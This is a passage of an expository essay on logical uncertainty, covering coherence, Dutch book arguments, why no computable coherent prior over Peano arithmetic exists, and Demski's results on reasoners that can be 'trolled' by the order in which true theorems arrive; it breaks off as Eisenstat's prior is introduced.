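# Making decisions with probabilities for mathematical claims that keep changing

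## Why anyone would give a mathematical claim a probability

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth logic already fixes but which the reasoner has not worked out. The usual example is a remote digit of pi. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage used this example to criticize his own theory of rational choice. To comply fully with the theory, a person who must risk money on such a digit would have to compute it first, which Savage thought wasteful when the computation costs more than the prize. He warned that an analysis of rational choice should be careful "not to prove too much", because some departures from the theory are unavoidable and a few even deserve praise.

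*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) considers the 10^100th digit of pi, which as far as Yuan knows nobody has the computing power to find. Most people would guess, and Yuan gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. This seems right even though the digit is already determined and mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits appear equally often in the long run. Mathematicians often make more refined guesses. For example, a reasonable probability that a large untested number N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for numbers near 10^100.

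Mathematicians treat open conjectures in the same way. In 2014, Yitang Zhang showed that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall in *Logical Induction* that this result tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that a distance of 2 is enough. Standard probability theory doesn't determine how much they should have raised it, and the problem starts with its axioms.

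### Coherence leaves nothing to prove

Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers, will serve as the example theory. A sentence of PA is a complete statement about natural numbers, with no variable left open. With some encoding, a sentence can also state what a given program outputs, or which digit pi has at a given place. A theorem is a sentence with a finite proof from the axioms. Now give every sentence φ a number P(φ) between 0 and 1. Yuan calls such an assignment coherent if it meets three conditions:

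- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a trivially true sentence.
- If φ and ψ are equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

With ⊤ in place of φ, the third condition gives P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1, which is uncontroversial. The second condition is much stronger than it looks. For a reasoner that accepts the axioms of PA, two sentences are equivalent whenever PA proves each from the other, so every theorem is equivalent to ⊤. Every theorem therefore gets probability 1, however long its proof is.

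Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point using implication. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. That claim is then a theorem, and every sentence implies a theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. If A implies B, coherence requires B to be at least as probable as A, because P(B) equals P(B and A) plus P(B and not A), and the first term is P(A). A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

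Coherence assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. By a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, a coherent assignment for PA amounts to a probability distribution over the models of PA, the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. Theorems hold in every model, so a coherent reasoner can be unsure only about sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as the sentence stating that PA is consistent (assuming that it is). It can't be unsure about any digit of pi, because a long enough calculation settles each one.

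*Bayesianism in Math* (2021), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, uses this to object to giving mathematical claims probabilities at all. The probability of the Riemann hypothesis (an unproved conjecture that bears on how the primes are spread out) is already 1 if it follows from the axioms and 0 if they refute it. If they do neither, the probability can lie in between, but no new theorem will change it, because theorems have probability 1 and conditioning on something with probability 1 changes nothing. A reasoner with these probabilities "has no need to do math", which makes it a very bad model of a mathematician.

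The post considers avoiding the problem by withholding probabilities from sentences that are hard to deduce and bounding them above and below by the probabilities of easier sentences. But the easier sentences that the axioms settle all have probability 0 or 1, so the reasoner learns almost nothing from the bounds. Another option is to weaken the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a version that requires probability 1 only for tautologies, the truths of propositional logic, which can be checked with a truth table. This requires less of the reasoner, but still too much for one with limited time, because the truth table for a formula with 200 separate letters has 2^200 rows.

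The objection is correct about coherent probability. Suppose someone gives the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 0.9 today and expects to revise it after reading a proof of something else. The 0.9 breaks the probability axioms if PA proves or refutes the hypothesis, and the revision breaks them if PA leaves it open. It doesn't follow that the numbers are useless. One could equally conclude, as Good and Savage seem to have done, that coherence is too strict a requirement for a limited reasoner and should be replaced with a weaker one.

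### Odds, bets and a sure loss

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, and it is easiest to follow when probabilities are written as odds. A probability of 0.75, for example, is odds of 3 to 1. The rule multiplies the odds held before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

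The philosopher David Corfield, in a comment under Yuan's post, applies the rule to a piece of school geometry. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is set to zero the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this test; Corfield's numbers give a wrong one a chance of 0.2. The arithmetic is one line:

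1:1 × (1 / 0.2) = 5:1, a probability of about 0.83.

People do reason this way, and the answer looks sensible, but the 0.2 doesn't come from the axioms of probability. Whether the formula passes the test is a matter of algebra, so a coherent reasoner would have given the result probability 1 before the friend spoke. The likelihood ratio would then have been 1, and the friend's report would have changed nothing. *Bayesianism in Math* makes a similar complaint about Corfield's book on the philosophy of mathematics, where he disclaims logical omniscience without explaining what formalism should replace the usual one. The complaint seems fair, and it applies to anyone who does arithmetic of this sort without explaining where the numbers come from.

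Probabilities matter for choice because, in the standard theory, an agent (anything that chooses actions) should take the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability. Economists have built on this rule since the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out. According to Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Savage showed in 1954 how to make a compelling case that people should act as though the probabilities were their own personal ones.

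Suppose Savage's bet pays $10 for naming the digit, and computing the digit costs $20. With a probability of 1/10 on each digit, a blind guess is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1. Computing first guarantees the prize but leaves the person $10 down. By the rule, the person should guess. But coherence forbids the probability of 1/10, so the theory's justification for not computing the digit depends on violating its own axioms.

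The main reason not to drop the axioms is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the early twentieth century. The argument treats a probability as a price. A reasoner who gives a claim a probability of 0.40 will buy or sell, for 40 cents, a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. For example, a reasoner might give 0.40 to the claim that some remote digit of pi is even, and also 0.40 to the claim that it is odd. A bookie can then buy one share of each from the reasoner for 80 cents in total. One of the shares must pay $1, so the reasoner is certain to lose 20 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the opposite case, in which both prices are 51 cents. There the bookie sells the reasoner the pair for $1.02, and the pair pays only $1. The reasoner is safe from both losses only if the two prices add up to exactly $1. A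 set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and it is synchronic if the reasoner can enter all the bets at the same time.

The reasoner can repair this particular fault without knowing anything about pi, because it only has to notice that one sentence is the negation of the other. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry, gives 0.5 as the intuitive probability that the googolth (10^100th) digit is odd, and giving 0.5 to each sentence makes the probabilities sum to 1. Similarly, two claims that attribute different outputs to the same program on the same input exclude each other. Garrabrant and colleagues ask a good reasoner to give such claims probabilities that sum to no more than 1 once it sees that they conflict, well before it can run the program.

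But a bookie who has computed the digit and found it even can buy "even" at 0.50 and collect $1. This carries no more risk than the first trick, since no consistent way of filling in the digits of pi would make the purchase lose. As Garrabrant and colleagues report, the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that to run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense, the bookie only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Full protection therefore requires logical omniscience, so the argument that was supposed to justify the axioms demands too much of the reasoner, in just the way that worried Savage.

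The argument is still worth keeping, because the reasoner with two prices of 0.40 has made a mistake that a little thought would fix. A better condition would rule out this first fault but allow the second. Ian Hacking (1967) and later Eells called for weaker Dutch book conditions. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), a set of conference slides that returns to Savage's passage, proposes working with rates of incoherence, so that a departure from the axioms can be a matter of degree. Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit the bookies, counting only betting strategies that an efficient program can carry out.

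### Two ways for a probability to move

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The first is that the input may depend on a coin toss the person did not see. They have to look at the coin to learn how it landed, and Bayesian updating handles that kind of news well. The second is that the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and the person has not done the calculation. They can find the answer by thinking for longer, without observing anything new, and this thinking ought to change the probability. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, similarly describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows a program but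 not its output. Soares and Fallenstein held that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this sort, and that no satisfactory theory of it existed yet.

The earlier prime number example shows how reasoning alone can change a probability. A number near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime. A reasoner who notices that its last digit is odd should double that to about 1 in 115, because this rules out the even numbers, which make up half of all numbers and almost none of the primes. If the reasoner then adds up the digits and finds that 3 doesn't divide the number, the probability rises to about 1 in 77. Both updates use only the number's digits, which the reasoner had from the start, and no new information about the outside world.

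A coherent assignment can change when the reasoner learns something its axioms did not already settle. Yuan's example is a reasoner who believes PA and then also comes to believe that PA is consistent. The new belief rules out some models and shifts their probability to the rest. But a coherent assignment can't represent the steps in the prime example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difference by comparing probability to a scale and logic to a tree. Possible worlds are the weights on the scale, and an observation removes some of them. The tree grows from its axioms and never finishes growing. Someone who doesn't yet know what a hypothesis implies doesn't know where on the scale to put its weight.

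That last difficulty also arises well outside mathematics. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule depends on what each hypothesis predicts, and working that out requires logic. Long before general relativity, astronomers knew about a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that they could not explain with Newton's theory. When physicists found that general relativity accounted for the anomaly, they took this as strong evidence for the theory. They had just learned that the theory implied an observation they already knew about. Textbook Bayesian updating can't raise the theory's probability in this case, because the evidence already has probability 1. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

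One partial remedy is to enforce the rule "if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A" only once somebody has proved the implication. Hacking suggested a method of this type. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that it doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when anyone would want them.

So a reasoner whose probabilities change as it thinks needs a standard other than coherence. The first question about any candidate standard is whether the revisions can settle without being exploitable, and neither property is guaranteed. No program can compute a fully coherent assignment of probabilities for arithmetic, so the reasoner cannot start with one and refine its knowledge. *Embedded Agency* says that if the reasoner treats each newly proved theorem as an observation and updates on it in the ordinary way, its beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

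The other question is whether an agent can keep the same rule for choosing actions while its probabilities for mathematical claims keep changing. An ordinary Bayesian can plan on Monday for anything it might observe by Tuesday, because it already knows what each observation would imply. A reasoner that is still working out implications cannot plan this way, because it doesn't yet know them all. On Tuesday it may see, from further thought alone, that Monday's plan was poor, or even that the rule that produced the plan was poor. An agent is reflectively consistent if it sees no gain in replacing its way of believing or deciding.

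Reflective stability is a stronger property than reflective consistency. The Alignment Forum's entry *reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if it would only ever build a successor, or rewrite itself into an agent, that thinks the same way in that respect. An agent that accepts any action whose expected utility clears some threshold will approve of a successor built to the same design, so it is reflectively consistent. But it may also approve of a successor that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, since it expects the results to clear the threshold too. It could therefore give up its way of deciding without finding any fault in it, so it is not reflectively stable in that respect.

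## No program can compute a fully coherent prior over arithmetic

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made two demands of inductive logic, the project of giving probabilities to the sentences of a formal language so that evidence can revise them. He wanted the language to be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and he wanted the probabilities to be accessible, because he thought of an inductive logic as a design for a "learning machine". Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, read the first demand as requiring at least the language of arithmetic, which is modest, since physics also needs real and complex analysis. They read the second as requiring computability, meaning that a program that always halts can calculate the probability of any sentence to any desired accuracy. They look for one fixed function to serve as a prior (the probabilities a reasoner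 holds before learning any of the relevant information), and they prove that no coherent function meets both demands.

### Gaifman's condition turns probability into truth

The axioms of coherence say little about sentences that begin with "some number" or "every number". Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that the particular cases should fix their probabilities:

P(some number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)).

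Gaifman's condition is natural for anyone who reads "all swans are white" as shorthand for "the first swan is white, the second swan is white, and so on". In 1982, Gaifman and Marc Snir built a framework on this idea. They added empirical predicates to the language of arithmetic and considered only models whose objects are the ordinary natural numbers. Mercier and colleagues show that this restriction implies Gaifman's condition. If 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only objects, then "some number has F" is true only in models where 0 has F, or 1 has F, or 2 has F, and so on.

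Without the condition, a coherent reasoner could be unsure whether PA is consistent. PA is inconsistent if some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from its axioms. Checking a given number is a finite calculation, and PA proves the result. If PA is consistent, the reasoner must therefore give probability 0 to the claim that a given number encodes such a proof, and to the claim that any number in a finite list does. Under the condition, the probability that PA is inconsistent is the limit of these probabilities, which is also 0. The reasoner must then be certain that PA is consistent, although PA can't prove it.

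The same reasoning works for more complicated sentences, one quantifier at a time. Suppose every sentence of a given complexity has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and we add "some number" to the front of such a statement. If the new sentence is true, one of its cases has probability 1, so the limit is 1. If it is false, all its cases have probability 0, so the limit is 0. "Every number has F" is the negation of "some number lacks F", so it also has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The function therefore gives 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood.

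No formula of arithmetic can define a function that gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. If one did, arithmetic could express "this sentence does not have probability 1", using Gödel's method for self-reference. If that sentence were true, it would have probability 1, which would make it false. If it were false, it would have probability 0, which would make it true. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. Arithmetic can define every computable function and many uncomputable ones, so a prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition is far from computable.

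Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem and addressed it by requiring definability only for sentences that apply empirical predicates to particular numbers, since the probabilities of these sentences determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this removes the reason for having arithmetic in the language. They seem right, at least for a reasoner who wants to bet on a digit of pi, because the restricted part of the language has no sentence about pi. Limiting the prior to sentences with few quantifiers doesn't help much either, because a computable prior would then cover only sentences whose quantifiers range only up to a stated bound.

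### Guesses that settle at an unknown time

Mercier and colleagues next drop Gaifman's condition and keep only coherence with what PA proves. The drawback is that a reasoner may now give a positive probability to "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction" and probability 0 to the same claim about each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. These beliefs are odd but coherent, because PA has models with extra objects beyond the ordinary numbers.

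Without that condition, arithmetic can define a coherent function. To construct one, we list all the sentences of arithmetic and start a collection with the theorems of PA. We then go down the list, adding each sentence unless the collection so far refutes it, in which case we add its negation. The result is a complete consistent extension of PA, meaning that it contains every theorem of PA, contains each sentence or its negation, and has no contradictions. The function that assigns 1 to the sentences in the collection and 0 to the rest is therefore coherent.

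A program can't carry out these instructions, because it can't tell in general that no refutation exists, but it can make provisional guesses. It puts the first sentence in the collection, searches for a refutation, and removes the sentence for good if it finds one, so this guess changes at most once. The guess about the second sentence depends partly on the first and can change at most three times. Every guess eventually settles, but nobody can tell when. If the program has searched for a year without refuting the first sentence, a refutation may turn up tomorrow or may not exist. A function is limit computable if some program produces guesses that settle on its values in this way.

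A function whose only values are 0 and 1 is useless as a prior, because conditioning never changes it. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several such functions. For example, one construction can start from PA plus "the first swan is white" and another from PA plus its negation. A mixture that gives each a weight of 1/2 is still limit computable, and seeing the swan changes it.

Mercier and colleagues don't think this satisfies Putnam's second demand. At any finite stage, the current guess may be far from the final value, and the reasoner doesn't know whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates converge, which the reasoner here does not.

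### From a computable prior to a complete theory

To prove that no coherent prior is computable, we suppose that a program computes one, P, and use P to build a complete extension of PA.

1. List the sentences of arithmetic, and begin with a trivially true sentence, which has probability 1.
2. At each stage, let C be the conjunction of everything chosen so far, with P(C) above 0, and let φ be the next sentence on the list. Since P(C) = P(C and φ) + P(C and not φ), at least one of the two terms is above 0.
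3. Calculate both terms more and more accurately until one of them is certainly above 0. An estimate of 0.003 with an error of at most 0.001 would be enough.
4. Add φ or its negation accordingly, and go on to the next sentence.

Step 3 always finishes because the program only has to detect that one of two numbers is not 0, even though it can't in general detect that a number is exactly 0. For every sentence, the resulting path contains either the sentence or its negation. The path is consistent with PA and contains all of its theorems, because P gives 0 to anything PA refutes. The program has therefore computed a complete consistent extension of PA.

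Mercier and colleagues also rule out coherent functions that a program can approximate only from below or only from above. Because P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), a lower bound on the probability of "not φ" gives an upper bound on that of φ. A program that approximates all the values from below can therefore approximate each of them from both sides.

The remaining step is to show that no program can compute a complete consistent extension of PA. This follows because no program can properly sort PA's provable sentences from its refutable ones. A program can search for a proof and a refutation of a sentence at the same time and report whichever it finds, but it will run forever on a sentence that has neither. A reader's comment under Abram's *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* explains that a proper sorter has to halt on every sentence. It must answer "provable" for the provable sentences and "refutable"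 for the refutable ones, and it may give either answer for the rest. Because no program can do this, the two sets are called recursively inseparable.

*Gödel's Theorem Without Tears* (Kirst and Peters, 2023) gives a short proof, following the logician Stephen Kleene, that no program can always halt and separate the programs that output 1 when run on their own code from those that output 0. Suppose a program S could do this, outputting 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Then we could write a program D that takes a program's code, runs S on it, and outputs the opposite digit. If S outputs 1 for D, then D outputs 0 when run on its own code, so S should have output 0. If S outputs 0 for D, then D outputs 1, so S should have output 1. S is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

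The same problem arises in arithmetic. For each program x, let S be the sentence "x outputs 1 when it runs on its own code". By going through the run, PA can prove S if x outputs 1 and refute S if x outputs 0. Any program that could sort the provable sentences from the refutable ones could therefore sort the two groups of programs. A computable complete consistent extension of PA would allow this, since a program could answer "provable" for exactly the sentences in the extension. So there is no such extension, and no computable coherent prior.

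Kirst and Peters prove this for a much weaker theory than PA and checked the proof in Coq, a program for verifying proofs. For any program that never misclassifies a member of either group, they also construct an input on which it gives no answer. Cheng (2022), in *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*, notes that the provable and refutable sentences of PA are inseparable in this more constructive sense too.

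The path argument applies whenever no program can decide membership in any consistent extension of the theory. Inseparability implies this condition, as *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) explains, but the condition can also hold without inseparability. *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) cites a theory that Andrzej Ehrenfeucht constructed in 1961, which has no computable consistent extension even though a program can separate its provable sentences from its refutable ones. The path argument therefore rules out a computable coherent prior for Ehrenfeucht's theory too.

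No program can separate the theorems of PA from its refutable sentences, and this also rules out priors that are only roughly right. Suppose a computable function, coherent or not, gave every theorem more than 0.6 and every refutable sentence less than 0.4. A program could then separate the two by calculating each value to within 0.1 and answering "provable" when the result was above 0.5. The same argument works for any gap around 1/2. A function that gives 1/2 to every sentence is off by 1/2 on every theorem and every refutable sentence, and no fixed computable function has a smaller worst-case error on those sentences.

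### What a reasoner can give up

One option is to stop requiring the reasoner to know all theorems. Hacking's proposal does this by enforcing an implication only after somebody has proved it. In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed requiring only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Mercier and colleagues suggest spreading probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent. Savage's bettor could have ten of these, one for each possible value of the digit, and give each a probability of 1/10. Nine of them contradict arithmetic, but the bettor doesn't yet know which nine. Mercier and colleagues would require only that P(B | A, A → B) = 1, so that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" is sure of B.

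A program can easily meet that requirement by treating every sentence that has no "and", "or", "not" or "implies" as its main connective as an independent coin toss, and using truth tables for the rest. The probabilities are computable, and B always follows from A and "A implies B". But this prior gives "every number equals itself" a probability of 1/2, so the requirement is far too weak on its own. The reasoner would have to learn most of arithmetic by conditioning on theorems. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes how someone who chooses the order of those theorems may be able to push the reasoner's beliefs up and down repeatedly while stating only truths.

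In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) object that relaxed rules such as Garber's don't match the gaps in anyone's actual reasoning, and that none of the proposals explains how to make decisions with the modified probabilities. They prefer to give up exact coherence and measure how far a reasoner departs from it.

Suppose that exactly one of three claims is true, and that a reasoner will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for $1 shares in them. A bookie sells the reasoner all three for $1.50 and later pays out $1, for a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The reasoner staked $1.50, so the guaranteed rate of loss is 0.50/1.50 = 1/3. More generally, if the prices add up to q > 1, the rate is (q − 1)/q. The earlier pair of 51-cent prices is a much milder fault, with a rate of only about 2%.

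The bookie could instead compare the profit with their own stake, in which case selling only the first two shares is better. Those shares bring in $1.30 and pay out at most $1, so the bookie is guaranteed 30 cents. The bookie risks 40 cents on one share and 30 cents on the other, so the rate of gain is 30/70, or 3/7. For a single mathematical quantity, Seidenfeld and colleagues use a neutral measure, the distance between the price and the true value. A theorem has a true value of 1, so a price of 0.50 gives a rate of 0.50.

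They show that an incoherent reasoner can still learn by Bayes' rule. A random point inside a circle has a 2/π chance of landing in the largest square that fits inside the circle. A reasoner who spreads probability over several values of this constant is incoherent from the start. But as the points come in, updating almost surely concentrates the probability on 2/π, and the neutral rate falls to 0. With the figures in their example, after 10^16 points the reasoner is more than 99.9% sure that the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2.

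This answers Savage for quantities that a random experiment can estimate, but it is less clear what the corresponding experiment would be for the Riemann hypothesis. Given the result about worst errors, no single computable function can keep the neutral rate below a fixed bound less than 1/2 on all provable and refutable sentences. Any general improvement has to come from revising the function.

That suggests replacing the single fixed function with a sequence of functions that improve. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) proposed using approximations to a coherent distribution, but warned that convergence alone guarantees little about the approximations a reasoner will actually use.

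Mercier and colleagues conclude that they are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that "learns logically". They do not cite logical induction, a 2016 method for computing a sequence of daily price lists that no efficient trader can exploit. It does much of what they want, since a program can compute each day's prices and the prices respond to new proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that the prices converge to a coherent limit, a probability measure over the complete consistent extensions of the theory.

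A logical inductor's sequence of prices doesn't get around the impossibility theorem. The prices on a given day can break the probability axioms, and the coherent limit is only limit computable. No program can take any sentence and any margin of error and compute a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of its limit, because that would make the limit computable. So the complaint about unknown rates of convergence applies to a logical inductor's limit too. The complaint has less force against the daily prices if being hard to exploit makes them good enough to act on, since a reasoner can bet at today's prices without knowing the limit.

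## A Bayesian misled by true theorems, and a prior that prevents it

The most conservative way to revise a computable prior is to keep Bayes' rule. The reasoner starts with probabilities that respect only propositional logic, and conditions on each theorem of PA when its proof arrives. Abram Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that whether the probabilities settle depends on the order in which the theorems arrive. Someone who chooses the order can push the reasoner's belief in an open claim as low as they like, then as high as they like, and keep doing this forever without saying anything false. Demski calls that person a troll, and a reasoner with this weakness trollable.

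### Halving the odds with a true theorem

Demski credits the simplest version of the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*. The proof starts with a claim X whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. It assumes that the reasoner gives every theorem a positive probability, because the reasoner could not condition on a theorem with probability 0. The troll needs a theorem Y for which P(Y given X) is at most 1/2.

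There is always such a theorem. Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given X. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given X. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by comparing these probabilities with 1/2, which no program can do. (If a program can only approximate the probabilities, the argument needs a gap. It then yields a theorem with a probability of at most 0.6 given X, and the troll works a little more slowly.)

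Since Y is a theorem, "X implies Y" is a theorem too, and the troll announces it. Before the announcement, the reasoner's probability covers three cases: X and Y, X and not Y, and not X. The announcement removes the second case and leaves the other two in their old proportion. So

new odds of X = P(X and Y) / P(not X) = P(Y given X) × old odds of X,

which is at most half the old odds.

For example, suppose P(X) is 0.8, or odds of 4:1, and P(Y given X) is exactly 1/2. The three cases then have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Removing the second leaves 0.4 against 0.2, so the odds fall to 2:1 and the probability to about 0.67. The revised probabilities are still computable, so the troll can find another theorem that the reasoner doubts given X. If its probability given X is again 1/2, a second implication brings the odds to 1:1. Eight more steps bring them to 1:256, a probability below 0.004.

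Mathematicians make the same kind of inference. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski points out that someone who learns of this implication may reasonably become less sure of the axiom. But every claim, even a true one, has endlessly many consequences that the reasoner finds doubtful.

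To push X up, the troll applies the trick to "not X". It finds a theorem Z with P(Z given not X) at most 1/2 and announces "not X implies Z". This at least halves the odds of "not X", so it at least doubles the odds of X. Suppose each step changes the odds by a factor of exactly 2. From 1:1, five steps down bring X to 1:32, about 0.03. Ten steps up then bring it to 32:1, about 0.97, and another fifteen down bring it to 1:1024. If PA leaves X open, and the reasoner never rules out anything PA leaves open, the troll can keep making each run longer than the last. The probability then comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 and never converges.

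This matters even if one doesn't care about beliefs that PA can never settle, because the troll can do the same to a claim that PA does settle, until someone shows the reasoner the proof or refutation. The reasoner can therefore be almost certain of the wrong answer just before it learns the right one, which is a serious fault if it has to bet before then.

A reader of Demski's post asked whether a fairer source of proofs would help. If "not X implies Y" always followed "X implies Y", the pushes might roughly cancel. This doesn't work, because the troll can follow the rule and still lower the odds of X by substituting "X implies Y" for Y in both theorems. The first becomes "X implies that X implies Y", which is equivalent to "X implies Y" and so halves the odds as before. The second becomes "not X implies that X implies Y", which is a tautology and leaves the odds unchanged.

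### Provability, and a troll that needs no skill

Demski proposed at the time that the reasoner should learn "PA proves Y" instead of Y. Its beliefs would obey a logic of provability called GLS, in which whatever PA proves is true. A program can decide what follows from what in GLS, so a computable prior can be consistent with all of GLS. Demski hoped that such a reasoner would react to each proof as its earlier self would have wanted.

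The trick still works if the troll instead targets the claim that PA does not refute X. By much the same argument as before, there is a theorem Y for which the reasoner gives at most 1/2 to "PA does not refute Y", given that PA does not refute X. The troll announces that PA proves "X implies Y". If PA refutes X, the announcement rules out nothing, because PA then proves that X implies anything at all. If PA does not refute X, then it can't refute Y either, since a refutation of Y would give a refutation of X. So the announcement keeps at most half of the probability of "PA does not refute X" and all of the probability of its negation. The odds that PA does not refute X fall by at least half, and this pushes down the probability of X too, because a reasoner that trusts PA can't believe X more strongly than it believes that PA doesn't refute X.

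In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, also from 2016, Demski shows that the troll can go through all the theorems of PA, without looking for suitable ones, and announce that X implies each one. He argues this for updates on provability, but the argument is shorter for updates on the theorems themselves. After n announcements, the original odds of X have been multiplied by P(Y₁ and … and Yₙ given X). If this factor never fell below some positive number, the reasoner would, given X, put a positive probability on all the theorems of PA holding together. After enough announcements, that probability given X would exceed 0.9, so each theorem would have more than 0.9 and each refutable sentence less than 0.1. A program could then once more separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible, so the factor must go to 0.

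According to *Embedded Agency*, a computable prior of this sort contains no correct hypothesis. That seems the best way to understand the result. Every complete theory the prior gives any weight to is wrong about some theorem, so a full list of theorems eventually rules them all out.

It also explains why the reasoner can't protect itself by predicting the troll. If the reasoner gives the next announcement a probability of 0.9 given X, the odds of X fall by only 10%, but 22 such announcements still cut them to about a tenth of their original value. Even if the reasoner became more confident each time, so that each announcement moved the odds less, the total effect would still have no limit. This holds even when the troll follows a simple schedule and the reasoner has far more computing power. Demski concludes that immunity requires giving up either the prior's computability or its coherence,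 or else weakening the reasoner's predictions so that it never becomes fully confident of some simple patterns.

A reasoner can protect itself from an outside troll by proving the theorems first, since a theorem it already knows changes nothing. But then its own search for proofs determines the order in which it learns them. Demski's main concern was this internal case, and he describes the troll as "only a personification of a bad proof-order". For example, a mathematician who hopes to refute X will derive consequences from it, and each doubtful one lowers her probability for X. A colleague who hopes to prove X will look for assumptions that imply it, and each one he finds raises his. The two could end up with very different probabilities because they searched for different theorems, although neither has made a mistake in logic.

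### Who chose the theorem

Demski reports a reply from a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the reasoner's mistake is to ignore where its information comes from. For example, someone shown a series of blue balls from a ball pit should conclude less about the pit if the person showing the balls likes blue.

Statisticians know this problem from reports that give only part of the facts. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), someone rolls a fair die and reports either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. If the result is 3 or 4, both reports are true, and a coin toss decides which one to give. A listener who hears "between 1 and 4" might give the number 3 a probability of 1/4. The correct probability is 1/6, because a 1 or a 2 always leads to this report and a 3 does so only half the time. The listener can condition on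 a report's content alone only if every result it allows was equally likely to lead to that report. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random.

The condition is demanding. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) shows this with the puzzle of the three prisoners. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will die, and a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will. The jailer says "b". If c will live, the jailer had to say "b". If a will live, the jailer could have said "b" or "c", and he says "b" with probability q. Prisoner a's chance of living is therefore q/(1 + q), which is 1/3 if the jailer tosses a coin and 0 if he never says "b" when he can avoid it. Crossing out b gives 1/2, which is correct only if q is 1. Even then, crossing out c when the jailer says "c" gives the wrong answer, because he would have said "b" if a were going to live.

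A small example shows how much it matters how a speaker chooses which theorems to state. Suppose X has odds of 1:1 and, if X is true, each of ten other claims is independently true with probability 1/2. The speaker picks at random among the true statements of the form "X implies Y", where Y is one of the ten claims. If X is false, all ten implications are true. If X is true, at least one of them is true with probability 1023/1024. A reasoner who knows how the speaker chooses should therefore move from 1:1 to 1023:1024, which barely changes the odds. A reasoner who conditions on the implication alone halves the odds to 1:2. The first reasoner should begin to doubt X only if the speaker states well over five implications, since about five would be expected to hold if X were true.

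In 2016 Demski had not found a good way to build such a model of the speaker into a prior over mathematics. Sam Eisenstat later found a way, starting from one of Demski's older priors.

### Eisenstat's prior

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) had defined the probability of a sentence using a randomly generated theory. A process draws sentences one after another, favoring short ones, and discards any that contradict the sentences already drawn. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it enters the theory at some point. These probabilities, known as the Demski prior, are coherent, but no program can check in general whether a set of sentences contains a contradiction. Demski's program therefore looks for contradictions only up to a time limit, which it raises from run to run. Its estimates converge to the prior, so the prior is limit computable but not computable.

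Eisenstat kept the drawing process and made two changes, which Demski described in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The full procedure is:

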